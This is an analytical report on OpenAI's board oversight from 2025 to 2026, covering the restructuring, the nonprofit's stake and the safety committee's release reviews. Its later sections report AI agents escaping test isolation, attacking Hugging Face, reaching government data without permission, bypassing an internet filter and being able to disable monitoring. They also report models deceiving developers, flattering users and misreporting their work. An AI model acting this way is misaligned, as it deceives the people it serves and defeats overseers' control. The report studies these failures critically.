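On 10 February 2025, a group of investors led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI. Altman turned the offer down on social media the same day, and the board rejected it four days later. Taylor said the vote was unanimous, that OpenAI was not for sale, and that Musk was trying to disrupt a competitor.

The board's rejection of Musk's offer isn't evidence that the directors constrained Altman, because he wanted to reject it too. The directors also had good reasons of their own. Musk owned a rival AI company, xAI, which was part of the bidding group, and the directors of a charity with a mission don't have to sell to the highest bidder. Musk also told a court that he would withdraw the offer if the board preserved the charity and stopped the conversion.

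The bid by Musk's group exposed a weakness in the December plan, under which the nonprofit would exchange its control for shares. The 26% stake it eventually received would have been worth about $41 billion at the $157 billion valuation, less than half of what the group offered. The comparison is rough, because a rival may pay extra to take over a competitor and a bid is not a completed sale. Still, the bid would have made it harder for the directors to convince an attorney general that a much lower price was fair.

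That month, OpenAI was reportedly considering giving the nonprofit special voting rights. This is the earliest known sign of a retreat from the December plan, though the reported aim was to keep Musk out.

### The reversal in May 2025

Opposition grew in April, when twelve former employees asked to be heard in Musk's lawsuit, arguing that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit roots. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, declined to join the lawsuit but was already conducting his own investigation. The investigation took a year and a half and covered OpenAI's first plan and then its revised one, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

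Meanwhile, investors pressed OpenAI to restructure quickly. At the end of March, OpenAI announced a $40 billion funding round led by the Japanese firm SoftBank, which could cut the amount to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. The directors therefore had until then to find a structure that the attorneys general would accept.

On 5 May, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Dev Newsletter's *State of OpenAI 2026* (2026), a timeline of the company, places the decision after discussions with the two attorneys general and feedback from civic leaders. Taylor gave the same explanation at the time. His account is fairly good evidence that outside pressure was decisive, because the board would have looked stronger if he had said that the directors had changed their minds about what was best for the mission.

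The attorneys general certainly had the means to exert pressure. They supervise charities and protect charitable assets, and could have gone to court to block the transaction. Some directors may always have wanted to keep control and welcomed the chance to blame the authorities. But the directors had let OpenAI publish a plan to give it up only four months earlier, and none has since claimed to have resisted that plan.

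In May, management still got much of what it wanted. The for-profit arm would become a benefit corporation, its investors would hold ordinary shares, and the limit on their profits would end.

### Settling the terms

The parties spent the next five months settling the details, including the nonprofit's stake and the terms of Microsoft's consent. *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit* describes the whole effort as 18 months of work by "an army of lawyers, investment bankers" and the two attorneys general. In September, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit's stake would be worth more than $100 billion.

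In its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, Public Citizen urged the attorneys general to reject that plan. It argued that OpenAI had been operating as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023, even though the nonprofit formally controlled it. On that view, giving the nonprofit more shares would not fix the problem, because it was not using the control it already had.

OpenAI gave California formal notice of the transaction on 10 and 13 October, signed a memorandum with California Attorney General Rob Bonta on 27 October and closed the deal the next day. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions that the California and Delaware attorneys general obtained before agreeing not to object. It calls the outcome "inherently contrary" to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the original proposal.

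Some of these concessions may have required little change from OpenAI. It promised to keep its headquarters in California, where they already were, and to preserve powers the board had given the SSC in September 2024. The directors deserve credit for creating those powers before the attorneys general made them a condition. The larger concession, continued control by the nonprofit, reversed a plan the same directors had endorsed.

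### What is known about the board's process

The nonprofit's directors had to get it a fair price for what it was giving up. But eight of the nine would also sit on the board of the company that benefited, whose investors wanted that price to be low. Boards with such a conflict often appoint a committee of directors who have no stake in the outcome and give it separate bankers and lawyers. It is not publicly clear whether OpenAI's board did so.

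OpenAI promised in December 2024, and again in May 2025, that independent financial advisers would support the size of the nonprofit's stake. It does not appear to have published their analysis, so outsiders can't check why the nonprofit received 26% or how the advisers valued the profits it was giving up.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records that Bonta agreed not to object partly because OpenAI had represented that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. He had his own advisers, but the memorandum leaves OpenAI responsible for the accuracy of the information, and he reserved his rights in case it was wrong. His agreement not to object is some evidence that the price was defensible, but it is not an independent finding that the nonprofit got the best price it could have.

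His consent also depended on approval by the nonprofit's board, so the directors had a formal vote. The memorandum does not give the vote's date or result. Renny Hwang, a deputy general counsel at OpenAI's operating company, signed for the nonprofit. One legal department often acts for a whole corporate group, and Hwang may have been following the directors' instructions. But this agreement was meant to protect the nonprofit from his employer, so a signature by a director or the nonprofit's own lawyer would have been better evidence that the nonprofit had bargained for itself.

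OpenAI has not said publicly whether any directors recused themselves from the vote. Altman had the clearest reason to do so, because he would run the new company. Excluding everyone who was about to join the company's board would have left only Kolter, so full recusal was hardly practical. The directors could have solved the problem earlier by recruiting several people with no role in the company to negotiate for the nonprofit.

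The board sought outside advice on philanthropy. In April 2025, OpenAI convened a commission to gather views on how its giving could address long-term problems, and it published the commission's report with the directors' thanks. The commission's task was to advise on how to spend the nonprofit's money, a smaller question than whether the nonprofit should control the business.

The reported requirement of a two-thirds vote to dismiss Altman seems to have come from OpenAI itself, since neither attorney general's agreement includes it. Nobody has said publicly who proposed it.

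### What the nonprofit's stake is worth

At closing, the Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion, which implies the whole company was worth $500 billion. The size of the stake does not affect the Foundation's control, but it determines how much of OpenAI's wealth goes to charity.

Selling new shares reduces the Foundation's percentage stake. In March 2026, OpenAI announced $122 billion of new equity at a valuation of $852 billion, which includes the new money. The existing shares were therefore worth $730 billion, or 730/852 of the enlarged company. The Foundation's stake fell from 26% to 26% × 730/852 = 22.3%, but its value rose to about $190 billion because the share price had risen.

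According to Sostav, OpenAI raised another $11 billion in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, as the first part of a round of up to $20 billion. The last row of the table assumes that this valuation also includes the new money.

| Date | Company's valuation | New equity | Foundation's share | Value of the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $500 billion | None | 26% | $130 billion |
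| March 2026 | $852 billion | $122 billion | 22.3% | $190 billion |
| November 2026 | $1.25 trillion | $11 billion | 22.1% | $276 billion |

If OpenAI raises the full $20 billion, the Foundation's share will be about 21.9%. These figures leave out shares issued to employees or used to buy other companies, which would lower the percentage further, and the Foundation's warrant, which could raise it.

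A future decision could test whether the directors defend the Foundation's stake. OpenAI has proposed that several AI companies each give the US government 5% of their equity. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not said whether its 5% would be new shares or existing ones, possibly the Foundation's. At the November valuation, 5% of the company is worth $62.5 billion. If OpenAI issued new shares, all shareholders would share the loss, and the Foundation would lose about $14 billion. If the Foundation supplied all the shares, it would lose the full $62.5 billion. Most of the Foundation's directors also owe duties to the other investors, who would lose nothing in that case.

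### What the nonprofit gave up with the profit cap

Under the 2019 structure, OpenAI limited how much each investor could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and later investors had lower limits. Profits beyond these limits would go to the nonprofit.

The old profit caps gave the nonprofit very little if OpenAI did moderately well and nearly everything if it became enormously profitable. Suppose the caps on payouts to all investors and employees added up to $1 trillion. OpenAI has not published the true total, and the actual terms were more complicated. If the company paid out $800 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the caps, while a 26% stake would bring it $208 billion. If the company paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the caps but would get only $2.6 trillion from its stake.

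The nonprofit receives the same amount under both arrangements when the total payout is the sum of the limits divided by 0.74, or about $1.35 trillion in this example. It gave up a claim that would pay only if OpenAI were extremely successful and received a share that pays at any level of success. The warrant gives the nonprofit back some of the gains from extreme success, but OpenAI has not published how many shares it covers.

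The exchange has advantages for a charity, and Not For Private Gain accepts that the stake lets the nonprofit start spending sooner. But it objects to losing the cap because the cap also limited investors' influence if OpenAI became exceptionally powerful. If AI made OpenAI rich enough to pay out trillions, the cap would have sent most of that money to the nonprofit, which has a duty to humanity. OpenAI was founded partly to prepare for such a future.

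Altman wrote in May 2025 that the profit cap made sense when a single company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not with many strong competitors. If he is right, OpenAI is unlikely to earn enough for the cap to matter, and the nonprofit gave up little. But then investors also had little to gain from removing it. They may have wanted ordinary shares, which are easier to value and sell on a stock market. They may also have thought extreme profits were likely enough to be worth having, in which case the nonprofit's directors should have demanded a good price. Without the advisers' analysis, outsiders can't tell whether the directors did.

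### Who protected the mission?

OpenAI argues that the nonprofit kept control and became one of the richest charities in the world. Both claims are true on paper. But Not For Private Gain notes that the $1 billion the Foundation planned to spend in a year is less than 1% of its holding, while American law requires an ordinary private foundation to spend 5%. Five percent of a $200 billion stake would be $10 billion. The comparison is a little harsh, because shares in an unlisted company are hard to sell and the Foundation was still hiring its first staff.

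Bonta's account supports the critics who credit the attorneys general. He announced that his office had "secured concessions" to ensure that OpenAI would use its charitable assets properly and prioritise safety. He had political reasons to claim credit, but his account fits the order of events. The directors endorsed a plan without nonprofit control, then restored that control after talks with his office and Delaware's. *OpenAI Report Card* concludes that OpenAI has met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control without fulfilling their intent.

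*OpenAI Report Card* also accuses OpenAI of quietly dropping safety from the nonprofit's mission statement during the restructuring. The 2020 version promised to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", a phrase that is now missing too (Fortune, 2026). Yet *Not For Private Gain*, which is also critical of OpenAI, judges that the company has kept its promise not to change the mission. That promise covers the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, so OpenAI could shorten the summary in its yearly tax filings without breaking the promise. It is unclear whether the directors approved the new wording.

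Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, doubts that any board could have done much better. She compares OpenAI with Google, an ordinary for-profit company, and with Anthropic, which combines a benefit corporation with a trust. All three claim to serve humanity, but she finds that they all put financial interests first when the two conflict, because developing AI takes so much capital. If she is right, OpenAI's directors could not have kept the old structure for long, whatever they thought of Altman. They could still have bargained over the terms. The most important term was control, and the attorneys general got the nonprofit more of it than its own directors had asked for.

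### What the jury decided

Musk gave the nonprofit $44 million between 2016 and 2020. In his lawsuit, he accused Altman and others of betraying the nonprofit's purpose. In April 2026, he asked the court to award any damages to the nonprofit and remove Altman from the board. Altman denied that OpenAI and Microsoft had tried to "steal a charity".

On 18 May 2026, the jury found for OpenAI because Musk had sued after the deadline set by the statute of limitations. A late claim fails even if the accusation is true, so the jury did not have to decide whether OpenAI had wronged Musk or whether the restructuring was fair to the nonprofit.

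The verdict is even weaker evidence about the rebuilt board. It was less than nine months old when Musk filed his federal lawsuit in August 2024, so claims that were already years too late must have arisen before the board existed. The judge had also removed the claim of breach of fiduciary duty a year before the trial, so even a victory for Musk would not have decided whether the directors of 2025 had done their duty.

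Taylor's court testimony is more useful here than the verdict. He described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization," which is close to the role it would have had under the abandoned December 2024 plan. He may still think of the nonprofit much as he did before the attorneys general intervened.

### The missing yearly report

The restructuring agreements require the company to publish, at least once a year, a report that demonstrates its progress toward the mission. This is stricter than Delaware's benefit corporation law, which requires a report only to shareholders and only every two years. But the agreements largely let OpenAI decide what the report contains. Ebrahim (2026), who teaches at Tufts University, points out that a benefit corporation's board decides how to weigh the public's interests and what to report about them.

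No such report appears to have come out by early December 2026, more than thirteen months after the restructuring. The memorandum gives no due date. On the most natural reading, the first report was due by 28 October 2026, but OpenAI could argue that a report on its first full year may come out after that year ends.

Not For Private Gain calls for the report to explain when the SSC has used its authority, what resources it has, and how managers told it about security incidents. It also asks about the promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The restructuring agreements require the company to publish the charter, but OpenAI has said little about how it would keep the promise.

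Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) shows that another AI company can produce such a document. It assesses Anthropic's progress in five areas, including AI safety and the sharing of AI's benefits, and ends with a commentary from the trust that oversees the company. Anthropic wrote the assessment itself, so it does not replace outside scrutiny. But a similar commentary from the SSC would give the public its first regular account of what OpenAI's safety directors asked for and whether they got it.

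The attorney general also has private sources of information. Members of the Foundation's mission and strategy committee must be available to meet his office twice a year, and senior managers every quarter. Relations broke down despite these meetings. When Bonta sued over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November 2026, he blamed an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

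According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, Bonta's lawsuit alleges public nuisance and unfair business practices. It also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has ruled on the allegations yet, and OpenAI says it investigated the attack openly and will keep working constructively with Bonta's office.

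## Has the board ever delayed or stopped a model release?

Zico Kolter testified that the SSC had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, but he did not name the models. His testimony is the most direct public evidence that any part of the rebuilt board has held up a product. In the cases outsiders can examine, managers announced every delay and withdrawal.

### How OpenAI decides on a release

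OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is meant to prevent "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. A new model goes through five steps:

1. Staff test the model's capabilities in each area during development and again before release.
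2. They compare the results with two thresholds. A High model significantly increases an existing risk, for example by helping a novice create a known biological threat. A Critical model creates a new kind of risk, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without human help.
3. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, recommends safeguards. A High model needs them before release, and a Critical model needs them during development too.
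4. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation.
5. The SSC oversees the decision.

Everyone in the first four steps works for OpenAI, so the SSC is the first reviewer that does not report to Altman. If managers rejected the SAG's advice in order to launch sooner, the SSC would be the main remaining safeguard. But the SSC reviews last and depends on the staff's tests.

In an interview soon after the October 2025 restructuring, published in The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, Kolter said the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". At the trial he mentioned its "final review" of models. The committee can therefore slow a release by asking for more data before that review, or for a delay because of it. The restructuring agreements go further than "request" and let the committee require a halt.

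OpenAI has since added earlier checks. In November 2026, it described a process in which a model must pass a safety review before employees use it for practical work. The SSC can object at that stage if staff bring the review to it.

### What Kolter said under oath

Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* on 12 May 2026 that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the transcript quoted in Not For Private Gain. On many other occasions, he said, the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review, which ended up delaying the model. He also said that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

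Six months earlier, Kolter had declined to tell The Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted or required changes to a release, because its proceedings are confidential. The public learned of the two requests only because Musk sued.

Kolter's testimony deserves some weight, because he was under oath and OpenAI's internal records could have contradicted him. But it also helped OpenAI's defence, and he had his own reasons to present his committee as effective.

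He did not say which models the SSC delayed, when, for how long or why. "Sort of formally" could mean a recorded vote of the committee or an email from its chair.

Delays caused by requests for data are even harder to interpret. If a test takes ten days and the launch is five days away, asking for the test delays the launch by five days, whether or not the committee has doubts about the model. Still, as Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach's study suggests, frequent requests are a sign that the SSC does more than approve what managers give it.

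### How much two delays prove

How much two formal requests matter depends on how many releases the SSC reviewed. OpenAI has not published that number, so the figures in this calculation are invented.

Suppose the SSC had reviewed 20 releases by May 2026, and that each review was independent of the others. If it objects to a share $p$ of releases, the probability that it has objected at least twice is

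$$1 - (1-p)^{20} - 20p(1-p)^{19}.$$

A committee that objects 1% of the time has about a 2% chance of objecting at least twice in 20 reviews, compared with about 61% for one that objects 10% of the time. Two delays in 20 reviews would therefore be good evidence that the SSC is not a rubber stamp.

But OpenAI releases new models and updates often, so the SSC may have reviewed many more than 20 of them. Kolter also reported exactly two formal requests, which is more informative than "at least two".

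| Releases reviewed (invented) | Share the committee objects to | Chance of two or more objections | Chance of exactly two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| 20 | 10% | 61% | 29% |
| 100 | 1% | 26% | 18% |
| 100 | 10% | Over 99.9% | 0.2% |

Exactly two objections are about 18 times as likely from the stricter committee if there were 20 reviews, but more than 100 times as likely from the committee that hardly ever objects if there were 100. The same testimony could therefore fit an alert committee or a nearly passive one. Counting the informal delays, which this calculation leaves out, would make the SSC look more active in either case.

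A high rate of objections would still not show that the SSC could win a dispute with management. Managers may have agreed to the two delays because they shared the committee's concern, or because waiting did the company little harm. A ten-day delay to finish a test does little harm if no rival is about to launch. Managers would probably resist a six-month delay to a finished model if they thought the risk was exaggerated and a competitor was taking the company's customers.

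Managers may also have chosen not to resist because they knew the SSC could require a halt. In that case, the lack of pushback would be a sign of the committee's strength. An email in which a manager argued against a delay and then gave in would help outsiders tell these explanations apart. So would evidence that a delay ordered by the SSC made OpenAI miss an announced launch date.

### The GPT-4o update and the open-weight model

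In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI withdrew it within days, after users complained. It later acknowledged that some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off, but that it had launched the update anyway because users in trials seemed to like it.

Excessive flattery falls outside the Preparedness Framework's three areas, so a model could pass all of the framework's tests and still flatter users excessively. The SSC's job is broader. Kolter told The Associated Press that it deals with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", and the article gives the example of a chatbot so badly designed that it harms people's mental health.

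Kolter's testimony does not establish whether the SSC reviewed the update. If the committee did review it, either it never heard about the testers' doubts or it did not think them serious enough to delay the launch. If it did not, OpenAI changed a product used by hundreds of millions of people without asking its safety directors. Managers withdrew the update in response to public complaints, so the withdrawal is not evidence that the board constrained them.

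The open-weight model that OpenAI released that summer is a more promising case. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run or modify it, so the developer cannot take it back if it turns out to be dangerous. Altman had planned to release OpenAI's model in June but postponed it because, he said, his researchers had done something unexpected. On 11 July he postponed it again for further safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas", and said he did not know how long this would take.

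OpenAI released the model on 5 August, 25 days later. Before the release, its staff had trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, to see what a malicious user might achieve. The SAG concluded that even this version stayed below the High threshold.

The July delay could be one of the two that Kolter described. It falls in the right period, and Altman gave safety as the reason. But he announced it as OpenAI's decision and did not attribute it to the SSC. OpenAI's managers also had good reasons of their own to be careful with a release they could not reverse. If the SSC did ask for the delay, its intervention looked to the public like Altman's own caution.

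### GPT-5.3-Codex and California law

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the release broke SB 53, a California law that requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI denied this.

The dispute is about one table in the Preparedness Framework. The table requires safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment" of a model rated High in cybersecurity. The risk description in the next column partly concerns models that also have "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. OpenAI argued that only models with both capabilities need the safeguards, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy.

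The critics' reading is closer to the literal wording, because the requirement does not mention autonomy. OpenAI's reading is still reasonable, since it ties the safeguard to the danger it is meant to prevent. But managers who want to launch a product have a reason to choose the more lenient reading. OpenAI cited its own experts, including the SAG, to support its reading. A ruling by the SSC would have been more persuasive, because its members were not trying to ship the model.

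In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and with the European Union's code of practice for AI. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI faces penalties under SB 53 if it fails to comply with this document. The group calls it a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework and lists four commitments that it leaves out or weakens:

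- stopping further development of a model that reaches a Critical level
- working with outside organisations to test models and safeguards (OpenAI now "may" ask for their input)
- making the SAG responsible for deciding which thresholds a model has crossed and whether its safeguards are sufficient
- covering models that OpenAI uses only internally

OpenAI has not withdrawn the Preparedness Framework, so these commitments remain its policy. But if Not For Private Gain describes the new document correctly, California may find it harder to penalise OpenAI for breaking them. The SSC would then matter more, because it can insist that managers follow the policy whether or not the law requires it.

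### Releasing a model at the Critical level

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, the first time the company had given a model that rating. In expert tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and combined them to take control of the computer running it. OpenAI released the model two days after the rating.

The Preparedness Framework contained no safeguards for a model with Critical cybersecurity capability. At that level, it instructs OpenAI to "halt further development" until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had been expected to add these to the framework before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI did not do so and was improvising Astra's safeguards "at the moment of need".

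OpenAI partly accepted the criticism. On 18 August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described new protections for its research systems and more monitoring of models' reasoning. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, and put the extra computing needed for the new monitoring at about 20%. Yet Not For Private Gain found in September that OpenAI had rated Astra as Critical without updating the framework.

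OpenAI also defended the framework's record when it first warned that Astra might be Critical. It pointed out that when its models approached the High threshold for biology in June 2025, it set out stronger safeguards, more testing and help from outside experts. It said it was applying the same principle to Astra.

Whether OpenAI broke its own rule depends on what counts as specifying a safeguard. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. *Path to Astra* describes the safeguards in some detail, and OpenAI could argue that this is specific enough. But *Path to Astra* announced both that the model was rated Critical and that OpenAI had concluded the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI therefore never publicly acknowledged a period when the model was Critical and the safeguards were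 not ready, which is the situation the halt was written for. An independent committee could have prevented this by requiring a written standard before managers decided whether they had met it.

OpenAI did have evidence that the safeguards worked. In its tests of attempts to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also built a test, based on the Hugging Face attack, that gave a model a very hard task and the chance to try breaking into surrounding systems instead of solving it. With production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted a break-in in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

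An outside test was less reassuring. On 28 September, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes how Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. The model often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real. The two sets of results come from different tasks, so they don't strictly conflict, but they do suggest that OpenAI's tests missed something important. The SSC could have asked for tests like the institute's before its final review, though outsiders do not know whether it did.

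OpenAI did restrict Astra at launch, initially limiting the model's strongest cybersecurity features to a small group of testers. It admitted that the limits would also prevent some legitimate work by organisations trying to protect themselves, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A safety committee might impose this kind of condition, but *Path to Astra* presents the safeguards as the company's work and never mentions the SSC.

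The SSC must at least have had the chance to stop Astra's launch. 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a user-posted article on a Chinese news site, says the SSC has the final say over new models, including Astra. It adds that OpenAI did not answer journalists' questions about Kolter's position and that he had not commented publicly on the recent safety incidents. The article is a weak source, but its account of the SSC's authority matches the restructuring agreements. If the SSC reviewed Astra, it accepted a Critical model without a written standard for Critical models. That could have been a careful judgement, since OpenAI had strengthened the safeguards, but the committee has not explained it.

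Christiano joined the SSC six days after the launch, so he had no vote on it.

### The model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns. The new version was more persistent in completing tasks but also more likely to do things without permission, and OpenAI had to weigh the two.

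The model was also reportedly more deceptive. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the model did not always tell users what it had or had not done. Jain described a trade-off in training between keeping a model within its instructions and keeping it from giving up at the first obstacle.

The decision hurt OpenAI commercially. OpenAI announced it the day before its annual developer conference, and Jackson found users promising to switch to Anthropic's models. He also doubts that OpenAI was trying to make the model sound powerful, since investors had been reacting badly to news about AI safety. This is the clearest case here of OpenAI giving up a valuable release for safety reasons.

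The decision is much weaker evidence about the board. A manager announced it and explained it by citing her own researchers' work. Jackson calls it "seemingly unilateral", meaning that OpenAI acted without any government, and does not discuss whether the directors had a part in it. In November, OpenAI presented the decision as an example of how it was pacing its own releases.

The SSC may still have influenced the outcome. Christiano, who had publicly argued that developers should slow down where necessary, had joined it 19 days earlier. Managers may have withdrawn the model because they expected the committee to object. But if the SSC had demanded the withdrawal, OpenAI would have had good reason to publicise it, because critics were asking for proof that the Foundation supervised the company. The confidentiality that Kolter cited in 2025 might explain why OpenAI did not, but the company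 can waive that confidentiality.

Management's own caution is enough to explain the decision. OpenAI's agents had recently entered government websites without permission, the company had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, and Altman was publicly calling for the industry to slow down. Another failure by a newly released model would have been very damaging. The cancellation was also a smaller loss than it might seem, because OpenAI plans to build later versions of GPT-6 from the same base model after correcting the faults.

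## What did the board do about the 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's agents?

OpenAI's agents entered several outside organisations' systems without permission in 2026. In the most serious case, hundreds of them attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. OpenAI said the SSC would oversee its investigation of that attack, and little else is known about the directors' response. Managers announced pauses in training, new safeguards and outside evaluators.

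### Ten weeks of warnings

The attack grew out of an internal test of how well OpenAI's models, including an unreleased one, could hack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from each other. Over the weekend of 11–13 July, about 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face's servers, steal credentials and copy private code. Agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own research systems.

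Not For Private Gain compiled the earlier warnings, many of them from OpenAI's later disclosures. Agents had been exchanging messages on an internal system since 12 May, and a team noticed that month but did not understand what it meant. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, four days before the attack.

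OpenAI did not realise that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face made it public. OpenAI told the public the next day, ten weeks after the agents' first messages. One OpenAI employee admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

These warnings look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time, and a few odd messages between test agents may not have needed a director's attention in May. The decision to resume testing in July is harder to excuse, because staff had already linked suspicious activity to the test. OpenAI was also poorly equipped to catch the problem. It has acknowledged that its automated monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, were not running on these tests.

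According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, California alleges that in another incident, in June, OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites. OpenAI notified the government only after a delay. A spokesman said in October that the company had notified affected organisations.

### What managers and directors did

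"None known" in this table marks a gap in the public evidence. The directors may have acted in private.

| Date in 2026 | Staff and management | Board or SSC |
|---|---|---|
| May | A team notices agents exchanging messages but does not see the significance | None known |
| June | Agents reportedly access Australian government data; OpenAI notifies the government late | None known |
| 27 June | Staff link suspicious activity to the test and let it continue | None known |
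| 4–7 July | OpenAI repairs a server that agents crashed, then resumes testing | None known |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI identifies its agents as the attackers and tells the public | None known |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training, and new safeguards | None known |
| 26–28 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report and restarts its largest training run | None known |
| By early September | OpenAI says the SSC will oversee the investigation | Overseeing the investigation, according to OpenAI |
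| 9 September | None known | The Foundation appoints Christiano |
| 12 September | Altman promises to admit independent evaluators | None known |
| By 25 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | None known |
| 28 September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | None known |
| Early October | OpenAI reports that agents inside the company could disable monitoring | None known |
| 16 November | OpenAI signs agreements with four outside evaluators | None known |

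The two pauses are good evidence that someone at OpenAI was willing to give up speed for safety. The first followed the Hugging Face attack and a preliminary finding that GPT-6 Astra might have Critical cybersecurity capability. The second followed a new escape on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

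The directors could have ordered either pause, but managers had their own reasons to stop, since another attack could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation. The decision to restart training on 28 August, 23 days before the September escape, is more useful for judging the SSC, because managers then had the most to gain from moving quickly. A sceptical committee would have set written conditions for the restart and checked that managers had met them. It is not publicly known whether the SSC did this.

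### Was there a channel to the directors?

The Caremark duty calls for a system that brings serious risks to directors' attention, and OpenAI committed to one in 2024. Its *Update on safety and security practices* said the SSC would receive regular reports on technical assessments of current and future models and on monitoring after release, and that the full board would receive periodic briefings.

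But OpenAI's system may not have covered the warnings before the July attack. A technical assessment mainly describes what a model can do and how dangerous it is, while post-release monitoring covers models that customers already use. An escape during an internal test might not appear in either.

OpenAI's written policies leave a similar gap. The SSC oversees OpenAI's decisions about safeguards under the Preparedness Framework, but resuming a test after a server crash probably isn't one of them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published two months before the attack, mainly covers released models. It also covers internal use "in some cases" for risks that come from getting around oversight, a description that fits the July attack well. But a procedure for assessing a risk doesn't necessarily require staff to tell a director when something goes wrong.

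Suppose an engineer had been alarmed by the crash on 4 July and told her manager. The manager might tell OpenAI's internal safety advisers, who might tell senior executives, who might tell the SSC. If the manager, the advisers and the executives each passed on half of what they heard, the SSC would learn of one incident in eight. OpenAI has told California's attorney general that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. At that invented rate, the SSC would have heard about roughly ten of them. Requiring every escape to be reported directly to the committee would avoid this loss, as would a staff hotline that bypassed management.

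Not For Private Gain could not establish in September whether anyone had told the SSC about the earlier escapes.

A court would probably not hold the directors liable for the July attack. If nobody warned them, they did not consciously ignore a warning. Under the Boeing ruling, messages between test agents would probably not count as a warning, because they do not look much like an attack on another company.

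By 21 July at the latest, though, the directors knew that agents could escape a test and attack outsiders. If a similar attack followed, they would find it much harder to defend their oversight. So what the SSC demanded between then and the September escape matters more, legally and practically, than what it knew in May.

Not For Private Gain also rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule for safety and security decisions because of the year's incidents. However, the rule binds directors, and the public evidence suggests that staff decided to continue testing on 27 June and 7 July. The rule has little effect if safety decisions never reach the directors.

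### Evaluators inside OpenAI

Outside evaluators could tell directors what managers leave out. OpenAI's first trial of the idea began on 21 July, the day it disclosed the attack. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, each sent a researcher to examine how OpenAI monitored its agents. OpenAI had identified its agents as the attackers only the day before, so it had probably arranged the visit earlier and not in response to the attack.

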